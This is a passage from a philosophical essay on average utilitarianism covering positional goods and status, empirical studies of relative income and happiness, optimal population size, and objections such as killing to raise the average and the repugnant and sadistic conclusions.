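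The argument is even shorter for two people. Choosing (20, 0) over (10, 10) gives Ann 10 more and Ben 10 less, and so does choosing (10, 0) over (0, 10). The second choice only swaps their places, so its two outcomes are equally good. By the stakes principle, (20, 0) and (10, 10) are then equally good too, so (20.1, 0) is better than (10, 10). With only one person on each side, nobody can object that this ignores the difference between one person and many. Anyone who thinks Ben's fall to 0 makes the outcome worse has to say that his loss counts for more because of how badly off it leaves him.

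## Status and other goods that depend on rank

The senior post that Ann and Ben competed for in the office example is a positional good. Economists and philosophers use that term in more than one way, and the differences affect what an average utilitarian should say about such goods.

### Hirsch's and Frank's definitions

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never clearly defined it. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his meaning as a scarce good whose supply, at least in the short or medium term, can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality. Some of these goods, such as Old Master paintings, are physically scarce. Others are scarce for social reasons. A status symbol stops conferring status once everybody has one, and a holiday resort is no longer undiscovered once crowds arrive.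 Growth gives people more money to bid for such goods without increasing their supply, and Hirsch thought this helped explain why growth had been so disappointing.

Robert Frank gave the term its usual meaning in economics in 1985, when he defined a good as positional if its value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with other goods of the same kind, as the value of a nice suit does. Both his definition and Hirsch's include the highest places in any ranking. Frank wrote that the number of such places is "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic". The definitions differ on other goods, since Hirsch counts the seashore as positional even though people enjoy the sea for its own sake, and Frank counts housing even though builders can always add more of it.

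An average utilitarian can treat the seashore like any other fixed stock and give access to whoever would benefit most, but goods whose value depends on rank need separate treatment.

### The constant mean of rank

Suppose your status is the share of other people who rank below you. In a group of five, the person at the top has a status of 1, and the others have 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and it stays the same if any of them trade places.

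The same is true of a group of any size. If there are no ties, every pair of people contains exactly one person who ranks below the other. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if we count the people below each member and add up the counts, we get n(n − 1)/2. We then divide by n − 1 to turn the counts into shares, and by n to take the average:

Mean status = [n(n − 1)/2] / [n(n − 1)] = 1/2

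Ties make no difference, provided that someone level with you counts as half a person below you.

If welfare rises in proportion to status, and at the same rate for everyone, then a promotion raises one person's welfare by as much as it lowers other people's, and an average utilitarian would have no preference between an aristocracy and the same society with its ranks reversed. If some people care about rank more than others, as Ann did, average welfare is highest when those people are at the top, though it seems odd to give people higher rank because they are vain.

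Equality of status can raise average welfare if each step up the ranking adds less welfare than the one before. This is the standard argument for redistributing income, applied to status. Suppose welfare is the square root of status. In a large population without ties, status is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and average welfare is 2/3, or about 0.67. If everyone is tied, each person has a status of 0.5 and a welfare of √0.5, or about 0.71.

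The result depends on how welfare rises with status. If welfare is the square of status, so that the last steps to the top matter most, mean welfare is 0.33 with a full ranking and only 0.25 if everyone is tied. Ties also have to be possible, as they are when a firm gives two people the same title.

### A race for rank

Competing for rank has costs, even when it makes no difference to the average who wins. Suppose that a firm will promote either Ann or Ben, and that the promotion is worth 10 units of welfare. Each of them can try to impress the firm by staying late for a few months, at a cost of 3. If only one of them does so, that person wins. Otherwise the firm draws lots. Their expected welfare is:

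| | Ben doesn't compete | Ben competes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann doesn't compete | 5 each | Ann 0, Ben 7 |
| Ann competes | Ann 7, Ben 0 | 2 each |

Ann gains 2 by competing whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. So both compete, and the mean falls from 5 to 2. One of them would have got the promotion anyway, so the competition adds only the burden of their effort.

An average utilitarian therefore has a reason to limit the competition, but no reason to change who wins it. In this example, a charge worth slightly more than 2 units of welfare would stop both from competing, so neither would pay it. Frank uses a similar analysis to argue for taxes on consumption.

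Hirsch called competition for positional goods a zero-sum game, but Tyssedal points out that one of Hirsch's main concerns was that it tends to leave people worse off overall. In Hirsch's example, more people compete for a fixed number of leadership jobs, so candidates need a longer education to get jobs that once required less.

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argued in 2006 that reducing the advantages of the best-educated candidates would benefit the others in at least one respect. Tyssedal replies with a case of ten candidates for three attractive jobs. If we narrow the gaps in their education without changing the order, the same three people get the jobs. If we remove the gaps entirely, employers need some other way to choose, and seven people still miss out. On this analysis, any rise in average welfare has to come from the time and money people save by studying less,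 and we should subtract whatever good the education would have done them or anyone else.

Some status contests are worth having because they benefit people outside the contest. If a surgeon's extra training lowers her welfare by 3 units and raises her patients' total welfare by 4, it raises the average even if her only motive is to outrank a colleague. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) argues that positional contests become more prominent as societies get richer and satisfy basic needs, and that some contests are worse than others. If so, a rich society has more to gain from discouraging the wasteful ones, but taxing all ambition would be a mistake.

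Curbing competition for status can also leave some people worse off. *Cardinal Sins?*, a mathematical model of conspicuous consumption, finds that people who compare themselves with others spend inefficiently. With what it calls rivalrous preferences, a better pattern of spending leaves everyone better off. But if people mind being behind more than they enjoy being ahead, the best pattern leaves the rich worse off. An average utilitarian would accept that if others gained more in total than the rich lost.

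### Evidence about relative income

Some evidence that people care about rank comes from what they say they would choose. In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between a world where they earn $50,000 and others earn $25,000, and one where they earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. Harvard Magazine reported that 48% of the 257 respondents, who were staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health, preferred the first.

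The result is striking, but the sample was narrow, and it doesn't show that respondents wanted superiority for its own sake. Some may have been thinking of goods like the house by the sea, which goes to whoever can outbid the others. A later survey experiment, *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005), found that most people cared about both relative and absolute amounts. Relative consumption mattered even for holidays and insurance, which economists usually consider non-positional, and absolute consumption mattered even for cars and housing.

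*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* goes further and rejects the survey evidence. It argues that the answers depend on how the survey is structured and how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show they want real income. Migrants who give up a respected position at home for a low-ranking job in a richer country seem to fit that claim, although some may still compare themselves with the people they left behind.

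Other researchers study how satisfied people are instead of what they would choose. Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched data on Americans' well-being to average earnings where they lived, which he estimated from residents' industries and occupations. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Luttmer (2005)*, the sample was 8,944 people in couples, followed between 1987 and 1994, and each neighbourhood had about 100,000 people. At a given income, people were less happy where local earnings were higher, with a coefficient of −0.21 on the logarithm of those earnings. Luttmer found no sign that this was because unhappy people moved to rich areas or because people changed what they meant by "happy".

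The effect of having richer neighbours seems to depend on the size of the area. In more recent American data, people reported higher well-being when their own ZIP code was richer and lower well-being when the wider metropolitan area was richer. This may be because rich neighbours improve local parks and schools, even if people feel worse when they compare themselves with them.

Luttmer's result concerns average earnings, so it doesn't show whether people care about rank itself or about how far they are from the average. Boyce, Brown and Moore compared these explanations in *Money and Happiness* (2010), using 86,679 observations from the British Household Panel Survey between 1997 and 2004. They measured rank from 0 for the lowest income to 1 for the highest, as in the definition of status above. After controlling for things like age, education and employment, they found that life satisfaction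 was 0.29 standard deviations higher at the top than at the bottom. When they included both rank and the logarithm of income, the coefficient on rank was 0.30 and the one on income was almost exactly zero. Rank also predicted life satisfaction better than did the average income of people in the same region, of the same age, or of the same sex and education.

Boyce and colleagues note that if only rank matters, changing the distribution of income can't change how much utility a society gets from income. But their evidence that only rank matters is weaker than it first appears, because income and rank rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The model with rank explained 8.38% of the variation in life satisfaction, compared with 8.26% for the model with income.

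They also found that people compare themselves mainly with those above them. Their model fitted best when each richer person counted 1.75 times as much as each poorer one. If r is the share of people below you, your rank as you perceive it is then:

r / (r + 1.75(1 − r))

Moving up through the bottom tenth of the ranking adds 0.06 to this number, while moving up through the top tenth adds 0.16. Perceived rank averages about 0.41 over a large population, but someone exactly in the middle has only 0.36. If this formula also described people who were all tied, making everyone equal would lower the average, unlike in the square-root example. That assumption is quite uncertain, because the formula comes from people with different incomes and may not predict how anyone would feel in a society of equals. Still, an average utilitarian can't just assume that equal status is best.

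FitzRoy and Nolan (2021), in *Income Status and Life Satisfaction*, returned to the question with 207,907 observations of 27,262 people in the United Kingdom, covering 1996 to 2017. They compared each person with people of similar age, education and region and of the same sex. Without tracking changes within individuals, they estimated these effects on a seven-point scale of life satisfaction:

- 0.138 for moving from the bottom to the top of the group
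- 0.038 for each unit of the logarithm of household income
- −0.064 for each unit of the logarithm of the group's average income

All three were statistically significant. FitzRoy and Nolan got results closer to those of Boyce and colleagues when they grouped people only by age and stopped controlling for health, so the finding depends partly on whom people compare themselves with. They consider the pure rank hypothesis implausible because it implies that the poorest households would gain nothing from extra money unless they overtook another household.

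It is risky to treat these estimates as causal, but suppose we do. Moving £500 a month from someone with £5,000 to someone in the same group with £1,000 changes neither their order nor the group's average income. The poorer person's satisfaction rises by about 0.015 and the richer person's falls by about 0.004, so average satisfaction rises. But if everyone's income doubled, average satisfaction would fall very slightly, because the loss from others having more would exceed the gain from having more oneself. Absolute income can therefore matter to each person even if a general rise in incomes does little for average satisfaction. The effects are small, though, and comparisons between groups at one time are an uncertain guide to what happens when a whole country gets richer.

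### Whether wants for superiority should count

So far the pleasure of outranking someone has counted like any other source of welfare. Harsanyi argued in a 1977 essay that social utility should exclude clearly antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought our obligations to others rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards Ann can't oblige us to help her hurt Ben.

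Other utilitarians have disagreed. Jeremy Bentham held that even the pleasure of seeing an enemy suffer is good, taken by itself. J. J. C. Smart thought that a universe containing only a sadist who wrongly believes that other people are in torment would be better than one with no conscious beings. On their view, malice is bad because of what it leads to. This is more consistent with the idea that welfare is what matters, but it means that the pleasure of a large enough crowd enjoying Ben's humiliation could outweigh his suffering, much as the football viewers' pleasure outweighed Jones's.

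Harsanyi's exclusion also conflicts with his own theorem. Suppose Ann can buy a bigger house and Ben a better car. Each purchase would make the buyer better off by 2, but envy would make the other person worse off by 3. If both buy, each ends up worse off by 1, so both prefer that neither buys anything. If we exclude envy, each appears to gain 2, so we rank the purchases above the outcome that both prefer. That violates the Pareto principle, one of the theorem's premises. Harsanyi could say that the principle applies only to the preferences that remain after the exclusion, but then we have to judge people's wants morally before we can use the theorem, and its premises no longer look "almost trivial".

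It is also unclear whether wanting to rank high is antisocial. A violinist who wants to be the best in her orchestra need not wish anyone ill. But if she wants only rank, she would be as satisfied if her rival broke a wrist as if she improved through years of practice. Most ambitions are mixed, and she probably also wants to play well. Someone who hates being looked down on wants something different, which equal status would satisfy. One could count the wish not to be below others and exclude the wish to be above them. Any ranking would then harm those lower down without benefiting those above them, so an average utilitarian would favour equal status wherever possible.

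In the race for promotion, the exclusion makes no difference. If we ignore the value of winning, the mean falls from 0 to −3 instead of from 5 to 2, so each person still loses 3 by competing. The exclusion matters more when one person's success harms others only through envy. Suppose Ann gets a pay rise worth 2 to her, and each of ten neighbours feels worse by 0.3. The average falls if envy counts, because total welfare drops by 1, and rises if it doesn't. Excluding the neighbours' loss seems right if they merely resent Ann, but less so if they suffer because people now treat them with contempt.

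Goetz, who gave the earlier nursing-home example, divided values differently in 2010. Non-positional values concern a thing's properties, while positional values concern its rank among things of that kind. As an example of positional values, he said that the very rich, judging from film-star memoirs he had read, had no opinion about how long a yacht should be and only wanted theirs to be the longest. Non-positional values can all be satisfied together, at least in principle. Goetz argued that it would be hard for an AI to satisfy everyone's non-positional values and impossible for it to satisfy everyone's positional ones.

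Goetz was right that not everyone can be at the top. But an average utilitarian doesn't need to satisfy everyone completely, and average welfare can change even when average rank stays constant. Goetz mentioned drugs that might heighten people's sense of high status and dull the pain of low status. If they worked, they would raise average welfare without changing anyone's rank.

### Ranking high in different groups

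A common reply is that there are many rankings, and people can care about the ones in which they do well. If Ann is better at chess, Ben is better at cooking, and each cares only about their own pursuit, both can be at the top of the ranking they care about.

The economist David Friedman argues in *The Economics of Status* that status is not zero-sum. In his view, people care about their status as they themselves see it, and because they have different values, two people can each rank above the other in their own eyes. Suppose a university contains equal numbers of rowers and actors, and everyone considers their own group superior. Each student then ranks, in their own eyes, above everyone in the other group and, on average, above half of their own. If status is the share of students someone ranks above, mean status is 0.75. With ten such groups it would be 0.95.

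Overcoming Bias' *Fragmented status doesn't help* replies that status depends on what other people think. The actors do not look up to the rowers, whatever the rowers believe. If a student's status is the average rank that everyone at the university would give them, mean status is 0.5 again, because each observer's ranking has a mean of 0.5. Friedman's argument requires people to care mainly about their own opinion, or the opinions of those who share it. Many people plainly do, at least some of the time.

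Will Wilkinson similarly argued that we can avoid positional conflict because the dimensions of status can multiply without limit. Crooked Timber's *Class, Flatus, Parties* (2006) quotes and disputes this argument. Some rankings, however, are hard to ignore. A Scrabble champion still has to deal with people who judge her by her job or money, and the British data suggest that income rank matters to many people even though they could compare other things. But the average can still rise if people give even some weight to the rankings in which they do well.

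High rank in a small group may also be worth less. FitzRoy and Nolan suggest that being in the top tenth of a group should confer more status if the group is large. They therefore tried measuring rank by counting a person's place from the bottom, which predicted life satisfaction better than the relative measure in some cases but not all. Splitting a group lowers average rank on this measure. In a group of 100, the average person ranks above 49.5 others. If the group splits into ten groups of 10, the average person ranks above only 4.5, so people would have to value their new positions much more to make up for the loss.

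### Persuasion and the illusion of status

If the desire to be superior to others causes conflict, perhaps people could learn to want something else. Goetz objected to the claim that people who want status really want what it can get them. Some people do use status to get other things, but others, given the choice, keep seeking more status. He thought an AI that corrected such desires would be overriding the values it was supposed to serve.

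One reader replied that he wouldn't want a machine to convert people, but that he trusted people to persuade one another to find happiness in things everyone can have, and did so himself all the time. Another suggested that people who seem obsessed with their position are often afraid of being unsafe or unloved, and that the obsession could go away if the fear did. That would correct a mistaken belief, which is easier to defend than replacing something a person values for its own sake. An average utilitarian has no objection in principle to either kind of change as long as mean welfare goes up, and that standard is more troubling when an AI can change what people want.

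The other proposal is to give everyone the feeling of high status without the rank. Readers of Goetz's post suggested simulated worlds full of convincing characters for people to outrank. These characters wouldn't affect the average if they felt nothing, but if they could suffer from their low rank, their welfare would count too.

Whether a false belief about her status makes someone better off depends on what welfare is. If it consists of pleasant experiences, someone who falsely believes that everyone admires her is as well off as someone whom everyone really admires, as long as she never finds out. Average utilitarianism would favour the illusion if it caused no other harm. But if welfare consists in getting what one wants, the illusion may do nothing for her, because she wanted people to really admire her.

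Goetz thought that even the feeling could not survive the change. He argued that if consciousness results from computation, only the formal properties of a value matter, so removing its zero-sum character destroys the value. But an athlete who wrongly believes she has won a race feels triumphant until someone corrects her, and her brain activity could be the same as if she had won. Her feeling requires her to believe that others are behind her, but that belief can be false. If she wanted to actually win, however, Goetz is right that no feeling can give her that.

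## Raising the average by having fewer people

Ann and Ben both existed however they divided the 100 units. If we can also choose how many people will share a stock, average and total utilitarians disagree, because the average goes up when fewer people share it. Critics have concluded that an average utilitarian should want a tiny population, and some add that she should be willing to kill to get one.

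### How many people should share 100 units

Suppose x units give a person a welfare of √x − 1, so that a life on less than one unit is not worth living. Everyone is alike and returns diminish, so for any given number of people equal shares are best. With N people, each gets 100/N units, and average welfare is:

A = √(100/N) − 1 = 10/√N − 1

Each extra person lowers this, so the average is highest when one person has everything. Total welfare is N times the average:

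T = 10√N − N

The slope of T is 5/√N − 1, which is positive below 25 people, zero at 25 and negative above.

| People | Units each | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 25 | 4 | 16 |
| 16 | 6.25 | 1.5 | 24 |
| 25 | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| 36 | 2.78 | 0.67 | 24 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same reasoning works for other stocks and other welfare functions. Let c be each person's share and w(c) the welfare it gives. A newcomer adds w(c) to the total but needs c units, which have to come from everybody else. Those units were adding welfare at the rate w′(c), so the others lose about c × w′(c) between them. The total peaks when the newcomer's welfare just equals that loss:

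w(c) = c × w′(c)

At 4 units each, w(c) is 1 and w′(c) is ¼, so both sides equal 1. Greaves derives this condition in *Optimum population size* and calculates that, for welfare functions economists commonly use, the best share is only about 1.5 to 2.25 times the amount at which life stops being worth living. In the example it is four times that amount, because the returns to a square root diminish more slowly. A total utilitarian would therefore stop adding people long before everyone's life was barely worth living, because the others would lose more than each newcomer gained. Some people will still find such a share too small.

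Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, point out that average utilitarianism recommends a population of one however large the stock is. If we had 200 units instead of 100, total welfare would be highest with 50 people instead of 25, but average welfare would still be highest with one. In a model that allows fractions of a person, average utilitarianism has no best population size, because halving the population would always raise the average. They favour ranking populations by the sum of the differences between each person's welfare and some critical level. If the critical level is 1, the best number of people for the 100 units is 6.

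### When people also produce

The argument so far assumes that the stock exists whether or not anybody works. This is false for most goods, because the people who use them also make them.

In a hypothetical village, N people grow 180√N units of food on a fixed area of land but have to spend 900 units on maintaining a dam. One person would grow only 180 units, too few to maintain it. With 25 people, maintaining the dam uses everything they grow. With 64 people there are 8.4 units each, with 100 there are 9, and with 400 there are 6.75. If welfare is still √x − 1, the average is highest with 100 people, who each have a welfare of 2.

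Output per head stops rising when a newcomer's extra output equals what each person already gets. In the village, this happens with the hundredth person, who adds about 9 units, the same as the average. Earlier newcomers add more than the average and later ones add less. Output per head plausibly follows a similar pattern in real economies. A very small society spends nearly all its effort on food and can't support doctors, teachers or printers. Greaves notes that people in a very large society run short of land and suffer from crowding and pollution. So average welfare should rise with population at first and fall later, and the average utilitarian's ideal population is the one at the peak.

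The total utilitarian's ideal is still larger. At 100 people, a newcomer takes 9 units and produces 9, so the others lose nothing and his own welfare of 2 is pure gain. If m is what a newcomer adds to output, the condition for the highest total becomes:

w(c) = w′(c) × (c − m)

Economists call this the Meade rule, and it reduces to the earlier condition when newcomers produce nothing. For the village it gives about 9,900 people with 1.7 units each and a welfare of about 0.3.

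The population size that gives the highest average wellbeing depends on how much fixed resources matter. Malthus worried that each extra worker would have less land to work with. Eden and Kuruc (2023) contrast this with a later literature inspired by the economist Paul Romer. Romer emphasised ideas, which everyone can use at once. If more people have more ideas, a growing population can make everybody richer, and an average utilitarian may want more people than there are now.

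According to Greaves, the first economists to write about optimum population almost all assumed that the aim was the highest average welfare among people alive at the time. Dasgupta (1997), in *Population, consumption and resources*, sorts later theories into variants of average and total utilitarianism and argues that both kinds are deficient. Many familiar arguments for reducing the world's population also assume that the aim is to raise the average, so they shouldn't persuade a total utilitarian. Greaves finds two prominent arguments that don't make this assumption inconclusive. The maximum number of people the Earth can support is also very uncertain. In a survey of 65 estimates, half were between 5 and 14 billion and another third were above 20 billion.

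Total utilitarians don't always want more people now, either. In *Optimal population and exhaustible resource constraints*, Lawson and Spears add an exhaustible resource to the standard economic model. If the planner discounts the future only slightly, giving more weight to population size can make the best population today smaller. That makes sense if people today would use up resources that a larger number of later people could have lived on.

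### Killing and the average of the living

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick objects that maximising average utility allows someone to kill everyone else if that would make him ecstatic, "and so happier than average". A participant in a 2010 LessWrong discussion thought the best solution for an average utilitarian was probably to kill everyone painlessly except one man and one woman.

Taken literally, the second claim ignores production. Two survivors would have no doctors or power stations, and in the village they couldn't maintain the dam. But the objection doesn't need such an extreme case. As one commenter on *Average utilitarianism must be correct?* put it, average utilitarianism recommends killing people who are happy with their lives but less happy than average. If half of a population has a welfare of 10 and the other half 6, the average is 8. If the second half dies, the average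 rises to 10, even if the survivors gain nothing.

Utilitarians often answer that killing has bad side effects, such as frightening everyone else. Nozick anticipated this reply. He asked whether it would be all right to kill people painlessly in the night without announcing it first, and whether we forbid murder only to stop potential victims worrying. A utilitarian who says so has to explain what the potential victims are worried about. If a person's death is no loss in itself, their fear is irrational, and it would be odd to base the prohibition of murder on it.

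Another possible answer is that the victims wanted to go on living. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, killing someone frustrates one of the strongest wants people have. But this can't lower an average taken only over the survivors, because the victims are no longer counted.

Nozick also told his readers not to object that the average would drop once the killer had died. He was right to dismiss that reply, because there is no average when nobody is alive. But it suggests a better reply, which is to stop averaging over whoever is alive at the time.

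### Counting whole lives

The average should cover everyone who is ever born, including the dead, but writers often average over only the living because the difference seems not to matter. In the comments on *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, a commenter who was apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, wrote that we should maximise average utility across all living people. He then corrected this to all people, adding that the dead are hard to help. The restriction to the living matters when our choices affect who is dead, as killing does.

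To see the difference, suppose that 25 people live on an island and nobody else ever lives. The island supplies 100 units in the first half of their lives and another 100 in the second, and each half is worth √x − 1 to someone who gets x units in it. If they share equally, each half is worth 1 to each of them, so each life is worth 2. Now suppose that halfway through, one of them, Ann, painlessly kills the other 24 and keeps the whole second supply, which makes her second half worth 9.

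| | Nobody kills | Ann kills 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Average among those alive in the second half | 1 | 9 |
| Average per half-life lived | 1 | 1.31 |
| Average per life | 2 | 1.36 |

Ann's life is now worth 10, and each victim's is worth 1 instead of 2. The victims lose 24 between them and Ann gains 8, so the total falls by 16. There are still 25 lives, so the average falls from 2 to 1.36.

The halfway position in the middle row includes everything the victims experienced before they died, but the killing still raises the average. This is because the 24 missing halves would each have been worth 1, which is less than the new average. Counting the dead is therefore not enough. The theory has to divide by the number of lives, so that a shorter life counts as a worse one, instead of just adding fewer years to the average.

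This makes it much harder for Nozick's killer to raise the average, because being happier than average isn't enough. Ann would have to gain more than the 24 that her victims lose. The extra units give her 8, so the killing itself would have to bring her more than 16. A man who killed billions of people for pleasure would raise the average only if he gained more than all of them lost, which would make him a utility monster.

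Killing can still raise the average when the survivors gain enough. If 36 people live on the island, each has 2.78 units in each half of life, worth 0.67, so the average life is worth 1.33. If 11 of them are killed halfway through, the remaining 25 have 4 units each in the second half, worth 1. The 11 victims lose 0.67 each, or 7.3 in total, while the 25 survivors gain 0.33 each, or 8.3 in total. The average over all 36 lives rises to 1.36, although every victim's remaining years would have been worth living.

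A total utilitarian reaches the same verdict, because the dead still count and the number of lives stays at 36. The total rises from 48 to 49. The remaining objection is the familiar one that a utilitarian will accept Ben's losses whenever other people gain more. That objection is serious, perhaps more so when the loss is someone's life, but it has nothing to do with averaging.

Averaging welfare over lives can make a killing wrong when total utilitarianism would allow it. Nozick asked whether it is all right to kill someone if you immediately substitute another person who will be as happy as the victim would have been. Suppose someone kills one of the 25 islanders halfway through life and creates a full-grown replacement, whose half-life is worth 1. Total welfare is 50 either way, so a total utilitarian is indifferent. The average falls from 2 to 1.92, because the same welfare is now spread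 over 26 lives, two of them short. This is the right verdict, though perhaps not quite for the right reason. Part of the fall comes from adding a person whose life is below average, which would count as worse on this theory even if nobody had died.

### The average as a gauge

One reader of the LessWrong discussion thought the objection was silly. A driver who wants to avoid a speeding ticket should watch the speedometer, but tampering with it won't help him. The reader argued that an average utilitarian likewise wants to make people better off and uses the average to tell how well she is doing. On this view, killing unhappy people raises the average without making anyone better off.

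The reader was told that average utilitarianism defines a better state of affairs as one with higher average welfare, rather than using the average as a gauge. If a killing raises the average and still makes things worse, the definition is wrong, and saying that everyone knows what was meant doesn't fix it. He replied that a charitable critic would repair the theory instead of mocking its literal wording, but granted that the objection might be a good reason not to program a powerful AI with the theory.

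Hardly anyone who likes the average wants to raise it by removing people. But "make people better off" isn't yet a theory. It implies that an outcome is preferable if it is better for some and worse for nobody, and if we add that gains and losses count equally, it gives the same ranking as the average for a fixed group of people. It doesn't settle whether one person with 100 units of welfare is better than 25 people with 4 each, since the extra 24 are neither better nor worse off in any obvious sense if they never exist. Someone who means only to help people has no reason to prefer the single person, and so isn't an average utilitarian about population size. Anyone who does prefer the single person on average-utilitarian grounds should say which average she means. Averaging over whole lives avoids most of the problem by changing the definition, without relying on what she obviously meant.

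If a storm, rather than Ann, kills the 24 islanders in their sleep, nobody has broken a rule, but anyone who averages over the living must still conclude that the storm made things better. It is therefore less useful to say that the theory only ranks outcomes and that killing is wrong for some other reason.

### Killing and preventing births

If we average only over the living, a small population is equally good however it came about. Whether Ann's 24 companions died or never existed, she has 100 units in the second half of her life and the average is 9. The two cases differ if we average over whole lives. If Ann had been the only islander from the start, each half of her life would have been worth 9, so the average would be 18. The average is 2 if all 25 live out their lives and 1.36 if Ann kills the rest. Counting whole lives therefore blocks the argument for Ann's massacre, but it still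 leads to the conclusion that one person should have the whole stock.

In 2009, Goetz asked whether we should really support one person with a utility of 11 over a million people with 10, as average utilitarianism implies. Nobody loses her life in the world with one person, so there is no victim. An average utilitarian can add that most of us don't think a couple does anything bad by having no children. But this shows only that people may have small families, not that a nearly empty world is better than one with a million people who are almost as happy.

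Goetz also asked whether it would be better to stop people from having children who would be born into below-average circumstances. The theory implies that the world is often better without such births, if nobody else's welfare changes. It doesn't follow that anyone may prevent them by force. Greaves points out that population policies range from coercion through mild incentives to providing contraception, and that at least some of these are clearly permissible. She also thinks that, on every plausible theory, it is better to limit a population to a given size through fewer births than through more deaths, given the suffering that comes with famine or war.

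Averaging over whole lives favors fewer births, but it can still rank a massacre above letting the births happen. If the 25 islanders have 25 children whose lives, after a drought, are worth only 0.5 each, the average is (25 × 2 + 25 × 0.5) / 50 = 1.25. If Ann kills the other 24 islanders before any children are born, it is 1.36. If the islanders live out their lives without having children, it is 2. The average utilitarian therefore prefers contraception to murder, but if contraception is unavailable, she has to say that the massacre leads to a better outcome than letting the children be born, although their lives would have been worth living. A total utilitarian would rank those two outcomes the other way, since the totals are 62.5 with the children and 34 with the massacre.

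## Raising or lowering the average by adding people

A total utilitarian would welcome the islanders' 25 children, while an average utilitarian would count their births as a change for the worse. Repeatedly adding people on the total utilitarian's grounds leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, which many philosophers reject, even if the island case alone may seem to favour the total view. The Repugnant Conclusion is that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people.

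### The repugnant conclusion

Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, for a total of one trillion. In a second population, everyone has a welfare of 0.01, so their lives are only just worth living. If the second population has more than 100 trillion people, its total is higher, and a total utilitarian has to call it better. However good the lives in the first population are, and however little above zero welfare is in the second, a large enough second population will have the higher total. Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

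Average utilitarianism avoids this, since the averages are 100 and 0.01 however many people there are. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, explains the attraction. If we hear that a population has an enormous total, we don't know whether its members are doing well or whether there are just very many of them. If we hear that it has a very high average, Grill thinks, we know that many of them must be living great lives. (That is usually right, though a utility monster would be an exception.)

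The view that Blackorby and colleagues favoured, which measures each person's welfare from a critical level, also avoids the conclusion. With a critical level of 1, each person at 0.01 counts for −0.99, so adding more of them makes things worse. Average utilitarianism also sets a level that a new life must exceed to improve things, but that level is the existing average, so it depends on how well off everyone else is.

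### What a new life does to the average

Suppose there are N people with a mean welfare of m, and we add n people who each have a welfare of x, without affecting anyone else. The total was Nm and becomes Nm + nx, so the average changes by:

(Nm + nx)/(N + n) − m = n(x − m)/(N + n)

Adding people raises average wellbeing if their wellbeing is above the existing average and lowers it if theirs is below. The direction of the change does not depend on whether their wellbeing is above zero, that is, whether their lives are worth living. Several objections to average utilitarianism follow from this.

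Parfit imagined a world whose only inhabitant suffers constant torture. If her welfare is −100 and we add a million people who suffer almost as badly, at −99, the average rises by 1,000,000/1,000,001, or almost exactly 1. Average utilitarianism therefore ranks the second world above the first, although a million more people have lives that are much worse than nothing and the original victim is no better off. Even if her welfare fell to −101 when the others arrived, the average would still be about −99, so the second world would still rank higher.

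An average utilitarian might argue that if you had to live in one of these worlds, not knowing who you would be, you would rather be at −99 than at −100. But the chooser prefers the larger world only because she is certain to exist in both. If she might not exist, she would have a million more ways to end up in agony in the larger world. Few people who consider the case from outside think the smaller world is worse.

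The second objection starts with a happier population of 1,000 people at 50, to which we must add either one person at −10 or 100 people at 40. Adding the one person lowers the average by 60/1,001, or about 0.06, to 49.94. Adding the 100 lowers it by 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91, to 49.09. Under average utilitarianism, it is therefore better to create someone whose life is worse than nothing than to create 100 people who would be nearly as well off as everybody else. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this the sadistic conclusion.

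Grill uses "Sadism" for a different implication, that adding a life not worth living can be good in itself. Adding such a life raises the average only if the average was already below zero, as in the torture example. The choice between one person at −10 and 100 people at 40 is more worrying in one respect, because it arises in a world where everyone is flourishing.

Critical-level utilitarians also face the sadistic conclusion. If the critical level is 1, adding one person at −10 lowers the value of the outcome by 11, while adding 100 people at 0.5 lowers it by 50. Total utilitarians avoid the conclusion because they never count adding a life worth living as a loss. If a view counts some of these additions as losses and lets small losses add up without limit, enough of them will outweigh the creation of one miserable person. The average utilitarian's version is harder to accept, though, because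 the people at 40 in the example are thriving, while those whose addition a critical-level utilitarian counts as a loss have lives barely worth living.

### The welfare of the ancient Egyptians

To find out whether a child would raise the average, we need to know the average welfare of everyone who is ever born. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, trace the resulting objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981 and to Parfit. Roughly 100 billion humans have been born so far. Suppose that 99 billion of them had an average welfare of 40.1, that the other billion lived in ancient Egypt, and that a couple today could have a child with a welfare of 40. If the Egyptians averaged 35, the average for all humans is 40.05, and the child would lower it. If archaeologists discover that the Egyptians averaged only 25, the average is instead 39.95, and the child would raise it.

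Besides being hard to find out, these facts seem irrelevant to whether the child's birth is a good thing. An egalitarian already thinks that the value of benefiting Ann can depend on how Ben is doing, so she can't object to every dependence of this kind. But she can say that Ann and Ben stand in some relation that makes inequality between them matter, and it is hard to see how a newborn could stand in that relation to a pharaoh's labourers.

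Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, gives a case in which whether humanity should continue depends on how happy past people were. Human lives have so far contained 100,000 units of happiness on average, on a scale where the best life today contains 1,000. Then the climate changes, winter disappears, and from now on each life will contain only 90,000. Every further birth would lower the average, so an average utilitarian must conclude that it would be better if people stopped having children and the human race died out.

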